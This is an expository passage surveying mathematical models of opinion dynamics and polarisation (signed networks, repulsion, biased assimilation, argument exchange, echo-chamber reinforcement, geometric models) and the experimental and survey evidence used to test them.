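*On the Definiteness of the Weighted Laplacian* (Zelazo and Bürger, 2014) gives the exact threshold for the strength of repulsion in a network with a single hostile tie. It treats the network as an electrical circuit in which each friendly tie is a resistor, with resistance equal to 1 divided by the tie's strength. The threshold is 1 divided by the total resistance between the two enemies. A path through one common friend has a resistance of 5 + 5 = 10, so the threshold is 0.1. Two such paths side by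 side have a resistance of 5 and raise the threshold to 0.2, which is why the gap in the table neither grows nor shrinks. (The paper's abstract gives the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem is correct.) Many short paths through the network hold enemies together much more strongly than long detours do.

With several hostile ties, the general test uses the signed Laplacian, a table built from the strengths of all the ties, with a minus sign for the hostile ones. For any set of opinions, the table gives a total to which each friendly tie adds its strength times the squared difference between its two agents' opinions, and from which each hostile tie subtracts the corresponding amount. If the total is positive whenever anybody disagrees, attraction outweighs repulsion and disagreement dies out. If some set of opinions makes the total negative, the table has a negative eigenvalue, and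 a certain pattern of disagreement keeps its shape while growing by a constant factor each round. Almost any starting opinions contain a trace of that pattern, so it eventually dominates.

The term "signed Laplacian" is ambiguous because some authors also use it for the opposing rule's matrix, which never has a negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is 0 if the network is balanced and positive if it is not, and when it is positive, all opinions decay to neutral. In one of Altafini's examples with three agents, changing a single tie from hostile to friendly raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0 to 1.2.

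Shi, Altafini and Baras show that, under the repelling rule, if friendly ties connect the whole group, directly or through other agents, the group reaches consensus at its initial mean when repulsion is below a critical strength, and opinions diverge from almost any starting point when it is above. If friendly ties do not connect the group, any repulsion between the unconnected parts makes opinions diverge, because a hostile tie between them always produces a negative eigenvalue, as *Optimal Weight Allocation of Dynamic Distribution Networks* (2018) confirms.

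A balanced network with two camps therefore always diverges under the repelling rule, although it settles under the opposing rule. In the five-agent example, the gap between the camps grows by a tenth every round, even though each hostile peer weight is only -0.02. A friendship between the camps ends the stable division under the opposing rule and leaves everybody neutral. Under the repelling rule, the group can agree on a non-neutral opinion only if there is such a friendship.

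A group can reach agreement even when many of its ties are hostile. Shi and colleagues (2013) consider a large group in which any two agents can meet and a random share of the ties are hostile. If friends move a fraction α towards each other and enemies move a fraction β apart, the group's expected opinions diverge once the hostile share exceeds α/(α+β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this threshold is three quarters of all pairs. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) uses models in which the group still agrees despite hostile ties, and examines when those ties make its joint estimate more or less accurate.

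The 2013 paper proves that once a group diverges under random pairwise meetings, the difference between any two agents, even friends, exceeds any given limit at some point. But some patterns of friendly ties bring a group to agreement however strongly enemies repel each other. Suppose four agents stand in a square, with friendly ties along the sides and hostile ties across the diagonals, and friends who meet both move to the midpoint between their opinions. If the agents on the top side meet, then those on the bottom, then those on the left and those on the right, all four hold the same opinion. Random meetings eventually produce this sequence, and after that enemies have no difference left to enlarge. The same holds for larger groups whose friendly ties include the edges of a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalents.

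### What limits on opinions do

Unlimited divergence is hard to interpret, because most opinion scales have ends. If opinions must stay on a scale, an agent that would move past either end stops there. The outcomes of the repelling rule then change as follows:

| Network | Unlimited opinions | Limited opinions |
|---|---|---|
| two hostile camps | divergence | one camp at each end |
| three or more mutually hostile camps | divergence | every camp at one end or the other |
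| friendly ties connect everybody, weak repulsion | consensus | consensus |
| friendly ties connect everybody, strong repulsion | divergence | every opinion swings between the ends forever |

Shi, Altafini and Baras prove the three results that replace divergence when agents meet in random pairs, everybody has a tie to everybody else, and repulsion is strong enough. The third result also requires that friendly ties still connect the group if any one agent drops out, and that friends move more than halfway towards each other. Stopping opinions at the ends of their range does not prevent consensus, because it never increases the difference between two agents.

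With two camps, the limits on the opinion scale turn divergence into lasting polarisation, and which camp ends up at which end can depend on chance. With three hostile camps, two must end up at the same end of the scale. They remain enemies, but the rule no longer moves them apart because they hold the same opinion.

The agents swing endlessly because their ties pull them in incompatible directions. An agent at one end eventually meets a friend from the other end, moves more than halfway across, and then meets enemies who push it the rest of the way. No real population is known to behave like this. *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* (2026) notes that neither rule alone accounts for all three of consensus, polarisation and clustering, and studies networks of two camps with friendly and hostile ties both within and between them.

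The limits of the opinion scale also determine how far apart the camps end up. Two enemies who start at 0.4 and 0.6 finish 1.0 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but would finish 3.0 apart on a scale from -1 to 2. The limits have the same effect in the distance model of Axelrod and colleagues, who limit opinions partly to stop repulsion from pushing agents apart indefinitely. Such models can explain when and how fast a population leaves the centre, but the final distance between its camps depends mostly on the scale the modeller chose.

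## Polarisation without repulsion

People may not move away from opinions they disagree with, although assuming such repulsion makes polarisation easy to explain. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) found that neither large differences of opinion nor dislike made people move away from others' opinions. Several models have no hostile ties or rejection thresholds but still produce camps more extreme than any of their members were at the start. In some of them, an agent can end up further from an opinion it has just heard, so these models are not always clearly distinct from models with repulsion.

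### Biased assimilation

In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same inconclusive evidence to people with opposing views, and both sides became more extreme. The researchers attributed this to biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that supports their views at face value and examine the rest critically.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built this into the French-DeGroot rule. They read an opinion x as an agent's support for one side of an issue and 1-x as its support for the other. The agent then gives extra weight to whatever support it hears for the side it already favours:

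x_i(t+1) = (w x_i + x_i^b s) / (w + x_i^b s + (1-x_i)^b (d-s))

Here w is the weight on the agent's own opinion, d is the total weight on its neighbours, s is the weighted sum of their opinions, and b is the bias. With b = 0 the rule is plain averaging.

Suppose an agent at 0.6 hears balanced sources, with an average of 0.5, and gives them as much weight as its own opinion. Without bias it moves to 0.55. With b = 1 it stays at 0.6, and with b = 2 it moves to 0.62. For any b above 1 there is a tipping point. An agent that starts above it ends at 1, and one that starts below it ends at 0. When b = 2, the tipping point is 1 minus the average of the sources. If that average is 0.7, an agent that starts at 0.25 ends at 0, even though most of what it hears supports the other side.

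When the five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 all hear one another, with equal weights and b = 2, they move to 0, 0.13, 0.35, 0.86 and 1.0 in the first round. They end with three agents at 0 and two at 1, whereas plain averaging brought them all together.

Dandekar and colleagues' main result concerns two equal groups that start on opposite sides of 0.5, at equal distances from it. Each agent has h times as many ties inside its own group as to the other, and puts no weight on its own opinion apart from the bias. With h = 3 and starting opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule gives these outcomes:

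| Bias b | After one round | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | both at 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 and 0.41 | both at 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1 and 0 |

In general, the groups go to the extremes if b is at least 1, settle on two lasting opinions if b is between 2/(h+1) and 1, and agree if b is smaller. The lower threshold follows from what happens near the centre. There, each round multiplies a group's distance from 0.5 by roughly

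b + (h-1)/(h+1)

The first term comes from the agent's own leaning and the second from the leaning of the agents it interacts with. The distance grows if the two terms add up to more than 1, that is, if b exceeds 2/(h+1). In the middle regime, the groups move apart only if their starting opinions are closer together than the two opinions they settle on.

The second term is always below 1, so under plain averaging, interacting mostly with like-minded agents delays agreement between the groups but cannot prevent it. Dandekar and colleagues prove a more general version for any network with mutual ties. They add up the squared differences of opinion across all ties, weighted by the strength of each tie, and show that averaging never increases the total. This measure ignores pairs without a tie, so disagreement over all pairs can still rise, as it did in the earlier example of two stubborn agents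 who each pulled a follower outwards.

They also ask whether recommendation systems polarise people who own "red" and "blue" books. One algorithm follows a random chain from a reader to one of their books, to another owner of that book, and then to one of that owner's books, which it recommends. This polarises only biased readers. A second algorithm, which runs many such chains and recommends the book they reach most often, polarises unbiased readers too. Anyone who owns slightly more red books than blue gets only red recommendations.

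Whether a biased agent moves away from opponents depends on the bias parameter b. Suppose an agent at 0.6 hears only a neighbour at 0.4 and gives its own opinion no separate weight. With b = 1 it moves to 0.5, with b = 2 it stays at 0.6, and with b = 3 it moves to 0.69. Someone who observes only the opinions therefore can't tell strong biased assimilation from repulsion.

A group can still reach consensus under some kinds of bias. *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias* (2024) proves a consensus result for a broad class of biased rules, including those under which agents move sceptically towards their contacts' opinions.

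### Exchange of arguments

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, have agents pass on reasons instead of opinions. Each agent keeps a fixed number of arguments in mind, which count as +1 if they are for a proposal and -1 if they are against it. Its opinion is their average. At each step a random agent i chooses a partner j and adopts one of j's arguments at random. If the argument is new to it, it forgets its own oldest one. The chance of choosing a particular partner is proportional to

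(1 - |x_i - x_j|/2)^h

where h now measures the preference for similar partners.

An agent with four arguments for a proposal and two against has an opinion of 0.33. If it learns a new argument for the proposal from a partner with the same opinion but different arguments, and forgets one against it, its opinion rises to 0.67.

The agent could equally well have become more moderate. If all the partner's arguments are new to it, and each of its own is equally likely to be the oldest, it has a two-in-nine chance of moving to 0.67 and the same chance of moving to 0. But extremes are hard to leave when agents prefer similar partners, because agents who hold only arguments in favour have no counterarguments to give each other, and the formula gives them no chance of meeting anyone at the opposite extreme.

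Differences can therefore grow out of complete agreement. In one simulation with h = 9, 100 agents all started at exactly 0, each with five arguments for and five against from a pool of 60. Neither averaging nor repulsion would have moved them, but their opinions covered the whole scale after about 10,000 steps and had two peaks after about 15,000. After about 30,000, nearly all the agents were at -1 or 1.

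Groups polarise in this model only if agents strongly prefer similar partners. When the strength of that preference, h, is 9, an agent at 0.33 is 38 times as likely to choose a given partner at 0.33 as one at -0.33. When h is 3, it is about three times as likely. In groups of 20, every run ended in consensus when h was below 3. One run in 500 ended in a split when h was 3, and the share rose as h increased further. Mäs and Flache doubt that people avoid dissimilar others enough to explain, for example, the growing divide over abortion in the United States. Groups polarised less when agents kept more arguments in mind, because extreme agents then took longer to forget any counterargument they picked up.

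This seems to contradict Dandekar and colleagues, who conclude that interaction among like-minded people cannot by itself polarise a society. Banisch and Shamon (2022) point out the disagreement in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, but the two results concern different rules for updating opinions. Agents who exchange arguments can learn something from somebody who agrees with them, which is impossible for agents who average opinions.

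Banisch and Shamon combine the two mechanisms. Their agents accept or reject each of four arguments for and four against, so opinions run from -4 to 4. An agent with opinion x adopts a new argument in favour with probability 1/(1 + e^(-βx)) and a new argument against with probability 1/(1 + e^(βx)), where β is the strength of the bias. Once it has heard all eight arguments, its opinion changes on average by

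2 tanh(βx/2) - x/2

An agent at 2 moves down by 1 if it is unbiased and by 0.24 if β is 0.4, but it moves up by 0.33 if β is 0.8. Near the neutral point the change is about (β - 1/2)x, so balanced information makes agents more moderate when β is below one half and more extreme when it is above. A β of about 0.5 best fitted the responses of 1,078 people in a survey experiment.

In simulations where the members of a group of 100 meet at random, unbiased groups take about 5,000 rounds on average to agree, usually on a moderate opinion. With β between 0.25 and 0.4, groups need fewer than 500 rounds, and practically all of them end up at one extreme. Above 0.5, two opposed camps can form first, and above 0.8 they almost always do, although nobody prefers similar partners. The camps eventually dissolve when one gains a majority by chance, but in one larger run with β = 1.2 this took more than 10,000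 rounds.

### Reinforcement on a changing network

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, do not model arguments. They assume directly that agents on the same side strengthen each other's convictions. The sign of an opinion shows which side an agent is on and its size shows how strongly, with no upper limit. Opinions change continuously:

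dx_i/dt = -x_i + K Σ tanh(αx_j)

The sum runs over the agents who are influencing agent i at that moment. The term -x_i pulls an agent without contacts back to neutral, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh rises from -1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so even an extreme contact has limited influence. The parameter α represents how controversial the topic is. When α is high, even a moderate contact has nearly the full effect.

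Suppose two agents at 0.1 are in constant contact and K = 3. With α = 3, each receives an influence of 3 tanh(0.3) = 0.87, far more than the pull of 0.1 back to neutral. Both become more extreme until the two forces balance, at an opinion of about 3. With α = 0.05, the influence is only 0.015 and both return to 0. If the agents start on opposite sides instead, at 0.1 and -0.1, contact moderates both and they move to 0 whatever α is.

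Who influences whom changes all the time. Some agents are much more active than others, and an active agent contacts m others, each of whom influences it in return with probability r. Near neutral, a shared leaning grows if influence is stronger than the pull back, which gives a critical value for α of about

1 / ((1+r) K m a)

where a is the average activity. This formula assumes that agents choose contacts at random. With K = 3 and the standard settings of the model, the critical value is about 0.54.

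Preference for similar contacts determines what happens above it. The chance of contacting another agent falls with distance d as d^(-γ), the same form as the recommendation filter of Sîrbu and colleagues. In runs with 1,000 agents and K = 3, all agents returned to neutral when α was 0.05. When α was 3, all agents became extreme on the same side if contacts were random, but two camps formed if γ was 3. With γ at 3, an agent 0.2 away is 1,000 times as likely to be contacted as one 2 away, so the camps hardly influence each other. Two camps formed even when the initial opinions ran from -0.1 to 1.9.

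The camps are temporary, and one eventually absorbs the other if γ is moderate. The time this takes grows at least exponentially with γ, so for strong preferences it never happened within a feasible simulation. The model also makes very active agents more extreme, because they receive more reinforcement. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion.

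The camps survive only because they lack contact with each other, so disturbing who hears what should weaken them. *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) proposes adding a random nudge to this model. According to *The impact of social media on polarization in the society* (2024), the nudge dissolves existing echo chambers and helps prevent new ones.

*Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) adds a cubic term to an averaging model and obtains two opposed camps whose opinions keep oscillating instead of settling.

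### Several issues at once

People who agree on one controversial issue often agree on others that have little to do with it. In *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020) extend the reinforcement model to several topics and find that such alignment appears when controversial topics overlap. They assume this overlap, whereas in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), campaigns can create the link between issues.

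Here an opinion is a list of numbers u, one for each issue, whose squares add up to 1. An agent who cares strongly about one issue therefore has less attention left for the rest. Agents do not influence each other. They all receive the same messages, and a message v is also a list of this kind. An agent's opinion becomes

u + η⟨u,v⟩v

rescaled so that the squares again add up to 1. The number ⟨u,v⟩ measures agreement: multiply the two lists issue by issue and add up the results. It is positive if the agent agrees with the message overall and negative if it disagrees, in which case the agent moves towards the opposite of the message. The strength of the message is η.

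Suppose an advertisement for electric cars also appeals to concern about the climate. Its position is (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is climate and the second is cars, and η is 1. An agent at (1, 0) cares about the climate and has no view on cars. Its agreement with the message is 0.8, and it moves to (0.96, 0.28). An agent at (-1, 0), who opposes climate policy, moves to (-0.96, -0.28). The same advertisement has made one agent like electric cars and the other dislike them, and an agent's view on the climate now predicts its view on cars. If the advertisement runs repeatedly, the two agents approach (0.8, 0.6) and (-0.8, -0.6).

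Polarisation can arise without any campaigner intending it. Hązła and colleagues prove that if messages are completely random, any two agents end up in complete agreement or complete opposition with probability one. The proof follows the angle between their opinions. A random message leaves the expected angle unchanged, but the angle itself keeps changing unless it is 0 or 180 degrees, so it can only settle at those values. Two agents who start 60 degrees apart, and so agree more than they disagree, therefore become complete opponents with probability one third. If the initial opinions are spread evenly in all directions, the population ends in two camps of roughly equal size.

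Competition between campaigns does not necessarily prevent polarisation. When two campaigners take turns at random, each with a fixed message, the population still splits into two opposite camps if the messages are similar enough. Polarisation is weaker if the messages are unrelated, as *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021) shows.

The model gives a cynical picture of persuasion, since a message and its exact opposite have the same effect. A campaigner cannot win over an opponent by arguing the point directly, and has to start from something they both agree on and proceed in stages. The model also leaves out issues on which nearly everybody agrees, although real campaigns often use them.

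Later versions let agents influence one another. This brings back repulsion, because agents who disagree overall now move apart. In *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*, Alidou, Baligács and colleagues (2024) show that weak repulsion is enough to polarise a group. In simulations with four issues, 100 agents split into two opposite camps, usually of similar size, even though attraction was nine times as strong as repulsion. They also proved that such groups polarise when there are two issues.

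*Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, 2025) extended the proof to any number of issues, for attraction and repulsion of equal strength. The only exception is a population split into two sets of agents with entirely unrelated opinions, as when one set cares only about taxes and the other only about abortion. Polarisation here includes full agreement, which a group reaches if its opinions start close together. The proof requires that any agent can influence any other, and it does not show how long polarisation takes.

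### Telling the mechanisms apart

All these models can end with two opposed camps, so a survey that finds two camps cannot show which mechanism produced them. The models differ more in what happens when particular people meet:

| Mechanism | What two camps require | Two agents who agree exactly | Two agents on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | large differences or hostile ties | no change | move apart |
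| Biased assimilation | initial leanings both ways and enough bias | become more extreme | move closer if the bias is weak, apart if it is strong |
| Argument exchange | different arguments and a strong preference for similar partners | can move either way | move closer on average |
| Reinforcement | a controversial topic and a preference for similar contacts | become more extreme, up to a limit | move closer |
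| Geometric model | messages that combine issues, and agents on both sides of them | stay together | do not influence each other |

The order in which people meet can therefore help distinguish argument exchange from repulsion. Suppose the members of a group first talk to those who share their views and then to those who do not. Argument exchange should push the two sides apart in the first phase and bring them together in the second. Mäs and Flache note that repulsion should push them apart only in the second phase. Only the first phase can distinguish repulsion from strong biased assimilation, because biased agents become more extreme when they talk to like-minded people.

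Online platforms offer a similar test on a larger scale. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models make opposite predictions about the effect of personalised content. Showing people more like-minded content increases polarisation if they exchange arguments, but should reduce it if opponents push each other's opinions further apart, because opponents then meet less often.

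The geometric model predicts that after a campaign ties two unrelated issues together, opinions on them should become correlated even among people who never discuss either. One-issue models cannot make this prediction. To test it, researchers would need to know who saw the campaign and what people thought before and after it. *Social Physics* (2026) notes that evidence on echo chambers varies across platforms and topics, and recommends measuring opinions, identity, network structure and exposure to content together.

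Even such data may not point to a single mechanism. Mäs and Flache suggest that argument exchange could create differences in a population that starts out united, and that repulsion could take over once the differences are large enough for people to notice.

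## What experiments and data on people show

Researchers have proposed far more update rules than they have tested. When Flache and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017, they knew of no research that measured how far apart two opinions must be before influence stops or turns into repulsion, although many models depend on that distance. Opinions are also hard to measure as precisely as the models require. Most surveys offer a limited number of ordered answers, and respondents may not all see the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 9 to 10.

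### Does influence stop at a distance?

The usual test is to ask people for an opinion, show them somebody else's and ask again. Under plain averaging, the change in a person's opinion should be proportional to the distance between the two opinions. Under bounded confidence, this should hold only up to a distance of ε, beyond which the opinion should not change.

Takács and colleagues ran this test with 89 sociology students in Groningen, who rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. The students then saw one other person's opinion at a time, each on a new issue. Over 617 exchanges, the average shift towards the other opinion grew almost linearly with the distance between the two opinions.

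*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 199 Dutch Facebook users, who read short texts for or against government action on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals. Here influence weakened with distance. The table shows the average shifts implied by each study's fitted curve, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Distance from the other opinion | Shift among the students | Shift among the Facebook users |
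|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 80 | 17 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | -5 (away) |

The Facebook figures are very uncertain. A model in which people moved the same fraction of the way towards another opinion, however far it was from their own, fitted the data just as well.

The straight-line relation between distance and shift among the students may be partly an artefact of unsteady answers. Suppose a student's settled opinion is 50, but the student answers 40 or 60 at random, and the other person's opinion is 60 and has no effect. If the first answer is 60, the distance is zero and the second answer is on average 10 points further away. If the first answer is 40, the distance is 20 and the second answer is on average 10 points closer. The shift therefore seems to grow with distance even without any influence. In the experiment, students who at first agreed exactly with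 the other person moved away by about 4 points on average, which fits this explanation. But unsteady answers can hardly explain the whole pattern, because in the neutral condition of a second experiment 35% of responses moved towards the other opinion and only 7% moved away.

Smooth curves could also hide a sharp cut-off. The second experiment, with 100 students and 850 exchanges, allowed a more direct check, because students often did not change their opinion at all. This was most common when the two opinions were close (75% of cases in the nearest quarter) and about equally common at middling and large distances (51%). Bounded confidence predicts instead that it should happen mostly at large distances.

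In an experiment with factual questions, people were influenced most by answers moderately far from their own and less by answers further away. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 59 people 15 such questions and had them rate their certainty from 1 to 6. Participants then saw another person's answer and certainty, and could revise their own. They kept their answer in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other answer in 4%. When the two answers were close, people usually kept their own and often became more certain of it. Even when the answers were very far apart, most people compromised if the other person was much more certain.

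A model that gives everyone the same confidence bound cannot reproduce this pattern. The model with extremists by Deffuant and colleagues comes closer, because it makes agents who are certain of their opinions more persuasive and harder to persuade. In Moussaïd and colleagues' own simulations, a minority who were certain also had a large influence, and experts making up about 15% of the group were enough to counteract the pull of a large uninformed majority.

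Other experiments disagree about how the distance between opinions affects influence. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, recorded 85 people's answers to 20 questions before and after influence. According to a 2022 review, *Opinion dynamics in social networks*, they found that the type of response depended on the difference in stated certainty and had no significant link with the distance between opinions. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) used a rule in which each person moves a certain share of the way to the group's mean, and tested its predictions on 861 people. Mäs, in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion*, reports that people's opinions moved linearly towards the average of others' opinions.

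Takács and colleagues cite another experiment with factual questions that found a linear effect, so the kind of question does not explain the disagreement. The scale may matter more, because someone guessing a quantity can be wrong by a factor of ten, and others may dismiss such a guess as a mistake. No opinion can be that far away on a scale from 0 to 100. None of these experiments found a distance at which influence stops abruptly.

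### Do people move away from opponents?

Takács and colleagues designed their second experiment to provoke repulsion. In just over half of the exchanges, students could first learn something unflattering about their partner, for instance that the partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma game or sent them a stigmatising message. This made almost no difference. Students moved away from the partner's opinion in 8.7% of these exchanges, compared with 7.4% of the others. After the partners had also exchanged persuasive messages, the figures were 9.4% and 7.6%.

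However, the treatment produced little dislike. Students' average liking for their partner fell only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, and three quarters of the ratings were at or above the midpoint. The experiment is therefore good evidence against repulsion from disagreement alone, but weak evidence about how people respond to someone they detest.

The ends of the scale can also hide repulsion. A person at 10 who sees an opinion of 90 can move 80 points towards it but only 10 points away. *Polarization on Social Media* corrects for this by assuming that opinions can lie beyond the ends of the scale, where a questionnaire cannot record them. Even so, it finds only weak signs of repulsion, at distances of more than about 80 points.

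The wording of the texts had a clearer effect than distance. Some texts appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm, which tend to persuade people on the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity. In the fitted model, strongly right-wing readers moved away from texts of the first kind even if they already agreed with the conclusion. This looks more like a hostile tie than a rejection threshold, because readers reacted to whose side the text seemed to come from. But the effect of wording did not hold up in a smaller follow-up survey a week later. A second study used posts written by other participants and found no measurable influence. Readers' answers changed no more than those of a control group who had read nothing.

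The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed a large sample of Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group money to spend a month following an automated account that showed them messages from politicians, organisations and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed a conservative one became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

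The two settings have little in common. The students saw a single number from an anonymous person at their own university, while the Twitter users saw a month of messages from prominent political opponents. Group identity may be what triggers repulsion, and Takács and colleagues deliberately left it out. The Twitter result also does not show which mechanism produced it. Republicans who examined liberal messages critically and found them weak could have become more conservative through biased assimilation, without wanting to distance themselves from liberals.

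Later experiments have not shown that such backlash is common. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* (2022) found little backlash from such news. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* discusses the Twitter experiment alongside a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced people's hostility towards political opponents. Both results can be true because the Facebook experiment used news outlets instead of opinion leaders, and because hostility towards opponents is different from disagreement about policy.

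Groups can also become more extreme without anyone moving away from an opponent. Gabbay (2019) describes an experiment in which groups of three shifted towards the extreme during online discussions, and presents a model that reproduces the shift. But Mäs reports an online experiment in which social influence reduced polarisation.

### Are people stubborn?

The main evidence for stubbornness is the small-group trials cited by Friedkin, in which the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted people's final opinions well. The trials are consistent with the model's assumption that people's first opinions continue to influence them during a discussion, but they do not show how long that influence lasts.

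A single before-and-after measurement cannot distinguish a stubborn person from one who changes their mind slowly. Suppose somebody starts at 0 and talks to a partner who stays at 1. Under the French-DeGroot rule with a peer weight of 0.2, the person moves to 0.20, then to 0.36, and gradually approaches 1. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a stubbornness of 0.6, and weights of 0.2 each on the person's present opinion and the partner's, the person also moves to 0.20 at first, but then only to 0.24, and never gets past 0.25.

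Takács and colleagues measured opinions again after a second stimulus and found much smaller shifts than after the first. This favours stubbornness over plain averaging with constant weights, but it could also mean that the second stimulus gave people little new information.

People with extreme opinions seem harder to influence. In *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data*, Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they agreed with a statement and how strongly, from 1 to 10, then showed them whether a partner agreed. The partner's influence was statistically significant but very weak. Participants with extreme opinions changed them much less than those near neutral. About 4% of the time, people switched sides and remained as certain as before. On unfamiliar topics, being asked for an opinion was enough to change it.

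This pattern is awkward for Friedkin's answer to Abelson, which relies on people near the mean being the most stubborn.

### Forecasting real surveys

A rule that describes single exchanges correctly may still fail to predict how a population changes. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four models on data from the European Social Survey, which has been conducted in many countries about every two years since 2002. The models were the Deffuant-Weisbuch and Hegselmann-Krause rules, the model that Carpentras and colleagues had derived from their experiment, and a model by Peter Duggins that combines intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

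They fitted each model to the earlier waves and then had it predict each later wave from the one before. The score was

V = 1 - (error of the model) / (error of assuming no change)

where the error is the average distance by which opinions would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than assuming no change scores 0.

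No model consistently scored better than 0 on any of the six series, which included British attitudes to immigration, Finnish satisfaction with democracy and Hungarian trust in other people. Fitting mostly produced settings that stopped opinions from moving, such as a confidence bound near zero.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras first checked that the method worked on data generated by the models. It did when opinions changed enough, except for Duggins's model, whose results vary too much from run to run. When opinions hardly changed, even the model that generated the data could predict less accurately than an assumption of no change. For example, if only one pair of agents meets between two waves, assuming no change is wrong only about that pair, but the correct model usually picks a different pair at random and is then wrong about both pairs.

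They chose survey questions on which opinions had changed substantially, and concluded that real opinions do not follow any of the four models. The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule might fail because it keeps the population's mean fixed, while events can move a whole country in one direction. If every opinion rises by 0.05 between two waves, predicting no change gives an error of 0.05. No setting of the rule can do better, because the error is never smaller than the difference between the predicted and observed means.

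The test is also stronger evidence against the models as forecasts than as descriptions of influence. The survey samples different people each time, so it cannot show who changed their mind. If one person moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.6 to 0.4, the distribution stays the same. The models also leave out news, elections and economic crises.

Matching the distribution of answers in a single survey is much easier, but is weaker evidence for a model. Flache and colleagues show that when French people placed themselves on a left-right scale in 2012, the answers had a large peak in the centre, smaller ones on either side and more at the two ends. Averaging could explain the central peak, bounded confidence the ones on either side and repulsion those at the ends. They add that the bounded-confidence model cannot produce such a pattern with noise alone. Devia and Giordano (2023), in *Classification-Based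 Opinion Formation Model Embedding Agents’ Psychological Traits*, obtain distributions similar to those in the World Values Survey from a model that includes stubbornness. Banisch and Shamon go further by checking their model of biased argument exchange against both individual responses and the overall distribution of opinions.

### Why ε is hard to estimate

A researcher could estimate a confidence bound by recording many encounters, noting how far apart the two people's opinions were and whether they changed, and looking for the distance at which change stops. This works in a simulation where all agents share one value of ε, but with people, quite different rules of opinion change can produce the same data.

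An average over many people can hide every individual's cut-off. Suppose each person moves half of the way towards any opinion within their own confidence bound and ignores the rest, and that these bounds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At distance d, a share 1 - d of the people still respond, so the average shift is

0.5 d(1 - d)

This rises to a maximum at d = 0.5 and then falls smoothly to zero, although every person has a sharp cut-off. *Polarization on Social Media* uses a formula of the same shape to represent people whose openness declines gradually. To distinguish a gradual decline from a sharp cut-off, researchers would have to show the same person opinions at many distances. The students in the first Groningen experiment had seven to nine exchanges each, all on different issues.

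Even complete data may leave ε undetermined. In the five-agent example, no amount of observation could distinguish ε = 0.2 from ε = 0.39 under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. The survey test has a similar problem, because opinions in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model stay still if ε is near zero or if agents hardly ever meet. An estimate near zero therefore does not show that people listen only to those who already agree with them.

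Online data are also hard to interpret because people choose whom they hear. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes two field experiments in which automated accounts that identified as Democrats or Republicans followed randomly chosen users. Users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own in the first experiment, and 4 times as likely in the second. People who block their opponents will not be influenced by them, which looks like a confidence bound in the data, even though they might well have changed their opinions if they had kept reading.

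### What the rules can be used for

The experiments support modelling a single exchange between strangers as averaging with a small weight on the peer's opinion, at least as a first approximation. People move less the second time, so the experiments do not support applying the same weight in every round until everybody agrees. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule is the safer choice for short discussions.

The evidence for bounded confidence is weaker, and in the long run it matters a great deal whether influence fades gradually or stops at a cut-off. If two clusters still each move 1% of the way towards the other in every round, the gap between them halves in about 34 rounds, whereas with a true cut-off it would never shrink. The exact thresholds for consensus are therefore properties of the models, not predictions about people. Bounded confidence may describe whom people choose to listen to better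 than how they respond to what they hear.

Models in which any large disagreement pushes people's opinions further apart have little experimental support, though they produce some of the most dramatic results. Including this repulsion in a model therefore needs a specific justification, such as open hostility between known groups.

Biased assimilation has better support from experiments, but its consequences are hard to predict. Banisch and Shamon's best estimate of the bias is close to the value at which balanced information stops making people more moderate and starts making them more extreme, so a small error in that estimate could reverse the prediction.

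## Opinion rules in robots and sensor networks

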